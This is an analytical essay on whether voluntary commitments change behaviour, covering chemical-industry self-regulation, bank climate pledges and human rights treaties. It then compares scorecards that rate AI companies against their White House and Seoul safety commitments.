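Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more directly by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant belongs to the programme but don't otherwise affect its pollution. In their example, local politicians in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. This makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for Dow, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's pollution. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar non-members should give a fairer estimate, provided that cleaner methods don't spread from one Dow plant to another.

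An early draft of their paper, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, shows how much selection can matter. Before correcting for selection, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee. After the correction, the difference was only 3% to 5% and might have been due to chance. The plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so even at the favourable end the programme had achieved very little. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found instead that membership raised pollution per employee by 15.1% and total pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about four years of progress.

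A pledge could increase pollution by making dirty firms harder for outsiders to identify. Once a dirty firm has the same badge as its cleaner competitors, it can put less effort into cleaning up. Sociologists call this decoupling. But since the estimate changed so much between the draft and the published version, it is safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution than that it made the pollution worse.

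The programme may have done better on accidents. The same two economists applied similar methods to 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Perhaps companies had selfish reasons to copy good safety practices once they had seen them, because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

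#### Adding outside auditors

To provide the missing checks, the association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a government report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme.

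Certification doesn't seem to have reduced pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, and they aren't entirely independent, because two researchers worked on both.

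The design of the audits is a likely explanation. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an earlier draft of the emissions paper that auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but not whether it had reached any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass its audit honestly and pollute as much as before. Outside certification may work better elsewhere. The certificate for members was modelled on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, and the draft cites two careful studies in which plants with an ISO 14001 certificate cut pollution more than plants without one. Another study of the standard found no such benefit.

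The draft also reports that government rules covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002. By then, most of what a member had promised was compulsory for everyone, so the promise could add little. It is hard to say whether Responsible Care hastened or delayed these rules. Michael Givel, whose work Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. If so, it didn't hold off regulation for long.

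### When companies that promise to police themselves improve

Responsible Care had little outside pressure behind it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities under varying degrees of pressure. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to self-regulation. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

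Surveillance helped, while threats didn't. In the compliance model, surveillance raises L, the expected legal cost of a breach. If the chance of a penalty of 20 rises from 10% to 25%, L rises from 2 to 5, which is enough to make even Birch pay for its tests. Surveillance also reassures each company that its competitors aren't cheating.

A threat at the moment of signing, by contrast, gives companies a reason to make the promise but may give them no reason to keep it. Alder would have signed without the threat, while Birch would sign to avoid action by the regulator. The companies that sign under threat will therefore include more like Birch and perform worse as a group, even if the threat changes nobody's attitude. This would be another selection effect. Short and Toffel give more weight to motivation, arguing that some forms of enforcement foster a company's sense of obligation and others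 undermine it. If threats only change who signs, regulators can use them without harming companies like Alder, but if threats cause resentment, regulators may lose some of the compliance that companies would have given voluntarily.

American nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation backed by a strong regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. The legal scholar Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not deserve all the credit.

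Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. The surveillance that made facilities keep their promises came from an agency that already had legal authority over them, which is a problem for anyone who proposes a pledge to make up for the lack of a regulator.

### Climate pledges by banks and companies

Banks made a similar collective promise about carbon emissions through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, set up in 2021 under a United Nations programme. The alliance wanted banks to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments and help the economy reach net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

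Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested the effect of such promises with official records of bank lending in Europe. From 2018, banks with a net-zero commitment cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, such as oil and gas and transport, by 20%. Banks without a commitment cut theirs by the same amount (The Japan Times, 2024), the same pattern as in the invented table of chemical companies. The promise therefore appears to have had no effect on the signatories' lending, although anyone who looked only at the signatories would have seen banks keeping it.

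A bank could also help by lending to cleaner businesses or by persuading its borrowers to change, and many banks say they prefer persuasion to cutting off a customer. The researchers found that net-zero banks didn't increase their financing of renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than other firms to set targets for reducing emissions, and didn't reduce their verified emissions any faster. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

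In an earlier version of the paper, which used data from 19 European countries, Sastry and colleagues found that the largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were more likely to make commitments. The dirtier chemical firms had likewise been more likely to join Responsible Care. Making a commitment also improved a bank's rating for environmental and social responsibility before the bank had changed anything.

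Defenders of the pledge can reasonably reply that the banks may have needed more time, since most of the promised reductions lay years ahead. They can also reply that expectations may have changed across the banking industry, affecting signatories and non-signatories alike. The lending data can't exclude this, but they don't support it either, since falling demand for loans or new climate regulations could have reduced lending just as evenly in both groups.

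The Alliance didn't last long enough to show whether more time would have helped. Members began to leave in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law. In April 2025 the Alliance gave its members more flexibility in setting climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). On 27 August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the organisation with a set of guidelines. UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme behind the Alliance, presented this model as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members agreed, and the Alliance closed on 3 October.

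The departures are weak evidence of whether the banks had meant their promises, since membership had become legally risky and some banks may have left only because their competitors did. The best evidence would be what each bank did afterwards, because a bank could leave the Alliance and still keep its own climate targets. Banks that want to keep their targets can still use the guidance. Relaxing the rules didn't save the Alliance, perhaps because its critics objected to banks acting together at all, however little they had agreed to do.

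A 2026 study compared eight kinds of climate policy used by companies outside banking. Only validated science-based targets coincided with lower emissions from a company's own operations. A company with such a target has promised a specific reduction, and an outside body has checked that the reduction is consistent with international climate goals. Unlike the audits in Responsible Care, this check examines the result the company is promising.

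The finding fits the idea that specific, checked promises work better, but it is a correlation. A company that already expects its emissions to fall has more reason to submit a target for validation. Testing eight strategies also risks a false positive. If none worked and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to work at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, unless the researchers adjusted for multiple tests.

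### Human rights treaties

Unlike voluntary commitments, human rights treaties legally bind the states that join them, but in practice they have a good deal in common with corporate pledges. The committees that monitor them can criticise a government but can't punish it. Other governments also lack the usual means of retaliation. They can raise tariffs on a country that breaks a trade agreement, but they don't respond to torture abroad by violating their own citizens' rights in return. These treaties therefore offer some evidence of what legal force adds to a promise when there is little enforcement.

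Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) was the first large statistical study of the question. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties often treated people no better than similar countries that hadn't, and in some areas they appeared to treat them worse. The results were more encouraging for full democracies. Hathaway argues that ratifying lets a government express support for human rights, and that because monitoring is weak, this can satisfy critics and reduce pressure for real change.

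Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which covers government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that ratification didn't generally improve a government's conduct and was sometimes associated with more repression. But governments behaved better in countries with stronger links to international civil society, measured by citizens' participation in international non-governmental organisations. They call this the "paradox of empty promises". A government may ratify a treaty for show, but the growing legitimacy of human rights also helps activists press it to change, much as the spiral model predicts. The evidence for this is indirect, since countries with stronger links may differ from others in ways that also reduce repression.

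#### Whether treaties constrain or screen

Selection is at least as serious a problem with human rights treaties as with companies. A government that tortures prisoners may ratify the Convention against Torture because it expects no consequences. Some governments that broadly accept a treaty's principles stay out for domestic reasons. The United States, for example, has never ratified the convention on discrimination against women. If enough insincere governments join and enough sincere ones stay out, a treaty will look useless or harmful even if it improves the conduct of some members.

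Selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is, as Jana von Stein showed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted this obligation were much more likely to avoid such restrictions. Von Stein argued that most of them would have done so anyway. Once she allowed for the conditions that led countries to sign, including ones that researchers can't observe directly, the obligation had little effect. The treaty had mainly separated countries that were ready to comply from those that weren't.

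Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can do both. A country might sign because it is ready to comply and then find it harder to change course when a crisis comes. They also objected that von Stein's statistical method depended on strong assumptions about unobserved factors. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they still found a substantial effect. The dispute is hard to settle because matching can miss hidden differences, such as a government's intentions, while a model that corrects for hidden differences has to make assumptions that nobody can check.

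A treaty that only screens, attracting governments that would have complied anyway, still has some use because investors can learn from it which governments are likely to keep their markets open. But signing it does not make a government more likely to do so.

#### Courts and movements at home

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons studied the effects of human rights treaties inside countries and described three ways a treaty can matter after a government ratifies it. It can put an issue on the national agenda that politicians would have preferred to ignore. It can give people a legal claim to bring to court. And it can help groups mobilise, because their members come to believe that they have a right to what they are demanding and some chance of getting it.

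This account predicts that treaties will matter most in countries that are partly democratic or in transition. In a stable democracy, people already have most of the protections the treaty promises. In a stable dictatorship, the courts obey the government and protest is too dangerous. In countries between these extremes, people have protections to gain and some means of gaining them. Simmons found that ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with improvement mainly in these countries. An average across all countries would have hidden much of the effect, which may be one reason earlier studies found so little.

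Simmons's explanation also helps show why legal force could matter without international punishment. A lawyer in a country with fairly independent judges can use a ratified treaty in court, but might have no legal claim based on a voluntary pledge. Simmons tried to correct for selection, but governments may ratify during a transition because they already intend to reform, and no correction can entirely rule this out.

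#### Whether the records got worse because the monitors got better

Most of these studies rely on scores that researchers derive from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the reports had become more demanding as monitors gained better access to information, looked in more places and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse.

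Suppose a government tortured 100 prisoners in 1980 and monitors recorded 30 of the cases. In 2000 it tortured 60, and monitors recorded 36. Torture fell by 40%, but recorded cases rose by 20%. If the government ratified the Convention against Torture between those years, the treaty will seem to have increased torture.

Fariss built a statistical model that allows the standard used in the annual reports to change over time. Its steadier baseline comes from records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers update as new evidence emerges. His scores show that respect for human rights has improved, and using them changes the relationship between ratifying the Convention against Torture and a government's conduct from negative to positive.

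David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged this result in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced the real data on common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and ran the model again. It produced the same improvement, which must therefore have come from the data on mass killings. These have become rarer, but a government can stop mass killings and still torture people. Fariss gave good reasons to distrust the finding that treaties make governments worse, but his positive correlation is weaker evidence that treaties make them better, because it doesn't account for which governments choose to ratify treaties and depends heavily on one kind of abuse.

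The same difficulty can arise wherever a promise leads to closer inspection. If members of Responsible Care counted their emissions more carefully than other firms did, they would have looked dirtier by comparison. A company that promises openness may likewise appear to have more problems than a secretive competitor.

### Which conditions recur

The condition with the broadest support is the presence of outsiders who can detect a broken promise and impose consequences for it. These were inspectors in Short and Toffel's study, a regulator in the case of nuclear power, courts and movements in Simmons's book, and civil society in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's study. Responsible Care had no such outsiders at first, and the auditors it later added did not examine pollution. Because these studies cover different subjects and use different methods, a single statistical mistake is unlikely to explain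 all their findings. The outsiders can be regulators, but they can also be people who can complain because of the promise itself.

Pledges also often attract the members with the most to gain from looking better. This was true of the chemical firms and the banks, and Hathaway suspected it of some governments. But von Stein thinks the countries that accepted the IMF's rule were the ones most ready to follow it. Researchers therefore can't tell in advance whether selection makes a pledge look better or worse than it is. This may depend on whether members expect anyone to notice if they fail to comply.

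There is less evidence that a promise should specify a result rather than a procedure. Responsible Care and the comparison of corporate climate strategies both suggest this, but they are only two cases, and neither separates the effect of the promise's wording from the effects of the rest of the programme. The idea is plausible mainly because outsiders can check a specific result more easily.

Some other conditions are each supported by only one study. Only Short and Toffel show that commitments work better when companies make them without an explicit threat, although the laboratory experiments on imposed fines are broadly consistent with this. Simmons's finding about partly democratic countries comes from one large project and has no clear equivalent among companies.

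The claim that poor performers are the least likely to keep their promises also depends on Short and Toffel, and there is some evidence against it. In an early draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care had its least harmful effects at the plants that had polluted most, and may have improved some of them. Cleaner plants were more likely to take the credit for membership without cutting their pollution. The findings might differ because a history of breaking the law isn't the same as a history of high pollution. Other members can teach a better method to a plant that pollutes heavily because it doesn't know one, but they probably have little to teach a plant that knowingly breaks the rules.

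## Scoring AI companies against their promises

Like Responsible Care, the two main AI pledges began without outside monitoring. Neither the White House in 2023 nor the governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 assigned anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists now do this, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Their scorecards consistently rank OpenAI and Anthropic highest, but differ widely on how well those two companies do.

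### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks.

| Commitment | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous flaws (red-teaming) | 3 |
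| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
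| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 |

Some of these commitments apply only to new models above a certain level of capability. In July 2023 this meant models more powerful than any already released, so a company still catching up with OpenAI's GPT-4 could release a weaker model without having to report on it. The White House's September text instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, and they have already lasted longer than the administration that negotiated them. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments.

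The Seoul commitments concern severe risks and leave more of the detail to the companies. Before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, each company had to explain in a safety framework how it chose its thresholds for intolerable risk and how it would keep risks below them. The companies promised to hold back a model only "in the extreme", when no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds, according to the text the UK and South Korean governments announced.

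Two less famous clauses matter for scoring, and outsiders can check both just by reading the frameworks. The first lets companies change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to publish their reasons when they do. The second says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

### Thirty checks on sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues gathered what each company had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and gave the company a point for every check its own documents satisfied. They didn't use leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and check, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

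OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). For example, it earned the point for sharing information with the government because it signed a memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. It missed one point on protecting weights because it disclosed no programme for detecting insider threats. It missed two on public reporting, for its models' limitations and the uses they are suited to. The other two points it missed were for empowering its trust and safety teams and for helping citizens understand AI, and no company earned the latter.

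Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper, and the published proceedings give 54% in the abstract but 53.3% in the results. The 53.3% is probably right, because both it and the paper's averages for smaller groups match the company scores if Adobe's score, printed as 36.7%, should be 50%.

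Small differences between companies' scores shouldn't count for much. A single check separates OpenAI from Anthropic, but the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven checks per company, partly because the commitments are so loosely worded. The paper calls their 75.6% agreement rate substantial, though two people who each said "yes" at random about half the time would agree on half the checks.

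The gap between early and late signatories is much larger, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories other than Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Both groups of signatories had at least fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Forum may also have helped, since it publishes technical guidance on this kind of commitment.

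The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports imply 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, passing two of the three checks. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since it may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public. The commitment also makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop their own models.

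The highest average score, 92.2% for identifying AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading. Only eight of the sixteen companies make models that produce audio or images, and many of the others got the points because they had nothing to label. Suppose a company scored 11 out of 30, including all four of these points for having nothing to label. Without those points, it would have 7 out of 26, and its score would fall from 37% to 27%. The eight companies with something to label still averaged 83.9%, so most of them do seem to have kept this promise.

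### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise had a deadline, which made it easier to check. On 19 February 2025, shortly after the summit in France, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that its tracker showed most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

More companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, another four had signed, and twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An earlier version of METR's index lists Nvidia among the companies without one. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.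 METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Some of the twelve would have had a framework anyway, because companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. But over half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This is only weak evidence that the deadline prompted the slower companies, because lawmakers in California and the European Union were preparing to require such documents at around the same time.

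### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and rated each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

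Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated the score of a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median.

Some of the weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found are failures to keep the Seoul promise itself. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders could not tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold, though the Seoul text says they should be able to. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly justifying the change. Companies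 were free to revise their frameworks but had promised to give their reasons.

These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so they don't cover the new policy Anthropic released in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of the scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

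The table compares the three scorecards for the companies that appear in at least two of them, along with Mistral.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues, end of 2024) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
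| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F (0.33) |

The remaining three companies in the Index are Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), all of them Chinese. Of the eight companies that were also in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta improved its score. DeepSeek, from 1.02, and xAI, from 1.17, fell the most. The general decline may be partly due to changes in the Index, which now also covers military use of AI and companies' responses to serious incidents.

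The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding, but it is hard to see in the grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B− in July, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, with clear definitions and outside reviews of its risk reports. A single grade can therefore hide the weakening of a framework's most important promise when the rest of the framework becomes more thorough.

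### Disclosure and conduct

All three scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little will probably score lower than one that runs quick tests and writes them up at length.

Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. For example, its Index describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own answer to the questionnaire.

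These scores can leave out relevant evidence from other sources. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests through in a week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites this as an example of weak implementation, but it could not affect OpenAI's score under the rules Wang and colleagues used. Similarly, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers usually report those results. This did not lower xAI's score of 16%, because they scored the framework as written.

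Even good evidence that a company did something doesn't show that it helped. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta told journalists that they had worked with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, wanted to know how much that work had reduced the risk to children, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). His team later gave Meta the "protect children" point, partly for that partnership, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The team had decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

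### How much depends on the grader

The same company can score well or badly depending on what the graders count, so Anthropic's 80% from Wang and colleagues is consistent with its 34% from Stelling and colleagues. Wang's team accepted the minimum that could reasonably count as keeping a vague promise, while Stelling's team compared the company's framework with practice in nuclear power and aviation.

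Rankings can also change depending on what a scorecard measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model might cause a catastrophe and how the company would monitor it after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considered things outside the frameworks, such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The first comparison is more useful for learning what Meta has promised, and the second is probably more useful for learning how safely it operates.

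Graders also have interests and opinions. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third in SaferAI's ratings. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its 24%. One of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though no company promised such an endorsement at the White House or in Seoul. The Index therefore partly measures how far companies agree with the institute, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promises.

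Letter grades also add some noise. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The July scorecard gives it a C, with an arrow to mark the decline, but the text of the same document still gives it a C+.

### What companies would have done anyway

When MIT Technology Review asked Bommasani in 2024 to assess the first year of the White House commitments, he said it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same steps without them. His team's later study wasn't designed to answer this and doesn't. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't support even the simple before-and-after comparison that researchers made for chemical plants.

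A high score may therefore reflect things a company would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which any company that wants customers has to do. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI would have met 24 of the 30 checks without signing anything, while a company that finished with 11 would have met only 4. The commitments would then have changed one thing at OpenAI and seven at the second company, the opposite of what the ranking suggests. Nobody knows the real numbers.

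The AI Safety Index includes two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Neither has published a framework, and their average score is 0.67. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed but didn't publish one either, average about 0.61. Four companies are too few to settle the question, but there is no sign here that signing without publishing a framework is associated with a higher score.

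### The companies' replies

The companies think they have done more than their critics say. Six of the seven original signatories answered MIT Technology Review's questions, and all six said they used internal and external testers. Only Inflection, whose founder Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft, declined to comment. Anthropic said the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested its Claude 3.5 model before release, and Microsoft pointed to a new cybersecurity programme. The magazine rated the testing "good" but thought information sharing needed more work, since it couldn't tell how much of the advertised activity was only for show.

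In other replies, companies dispute what a commitment requires, which is applicatory contestation. Under the White House text, testers should look for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. When Transformer asked why Meta didn't appear to test for it, a spokesperson said that Meta tests instead for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. Meta has also claimed to meet the commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and did not give Meta a second point for information sharing. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but never specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

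In each case the company accepts that the commitment applies to it and argues that it has complied. Such disputes can make a norm more precise if somebody settles them, but here nobody has the authority to. Meta can therefore continue to believe that it shares information even though Wang and colleagues mark it down. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that there is no forum before which AI companies must justify their safety decisions. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley told MIT Technology Review that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

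Anthropic has made its claims easier to check than most companies have, by keeping a web page that lists every commitment it has made beside the steps it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend that others do the same, though they add that the page doesn't prove that Anthropic meets their standard. When a company has no such page, outsiders have to ask it what it has done. In December 2024, seventeen months after Amazon made its commitments, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office for a statement on its progress.

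### Whether cost, visibility or vagueness explains the pattern

Companies keep some of these promises far more often than others. The table lists six of the checks Wang and colleagues used. The last three columns are rough judgements and not part of their study.

| Check | Companies that met it (of 16) | Expensive? | Easy for outsiders to see? | Vague? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | no | yes | no |
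| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | no | yes | no |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | somewhat | no | no |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | possibly | no | yes |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | no | yes | yes |

The first four rows fit the compliance model well. Companies do what is cheap and earns them credit, and less of what is expensive and hidden. But cost and visibility change together in these rows, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Low visibility also lowers a company's score directly, because the researchers can only count what they can see.

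A bug bounty costs a large company little, and secrecy can't explain a low score, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Yet the average score for this commitment was only 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero. So it isn't enough that outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise, unless someone whose opinion matters to the company does check. Customers read about what a new model can do, but very few read the terms of a bug bounty. Companies may also be reluctant to offer a bounty because it invites strangers to find embarrassing faults.

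Labelling AI-generated content is a contrasting case that supports the same view. Most of the companies that make images or audio do it, even though it takes real engineering work. Six of those eight companies sit on the steering committee of the industry body that sets the main technical standard. If a company ignored the standard, its peers would notice, which is closer to the conditions for a norm than anything else in the study.

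Vagueness affects the scores more clearly than it affects conduct. It can lower them, as it did for the commitment to help citizens understand AI, because the scorers had to invent a standard and no company met it. It can also raise them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the bug bounty commitment is so loosely worded that a scheme excluding many problems with the models themselves arguably complies. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety rules.

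Companies write their own frameworks, so the vagueness in them is partly a choice. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between the best available practice and the typical company in risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied its peers' best provisions would score 75% there, but the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail anything close to an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A risk executive and an internal audit would cost little compared with training a model, and other industries have had both for decades. But they would limit the chief executive's freedom to decide, and wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" preserves that same freedom.

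The promise to hold back a dangerous model is probably the best evidence that cost matters independently of visibility. It is the most prominent promise in the Seoul text, and journalists notice when a company changes it, so low visibility can't explain why four of the leading companies have weakened theirs. It is also potentially the most expensive promise, because a company that stops while its rivals continue could lose its place in the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments in this way, since rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety. If so, we should expect companies to keep publishing frameworks, which costs little, while loosening the provisions that could delay a release.

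## What AI companies did when a pledge became costly

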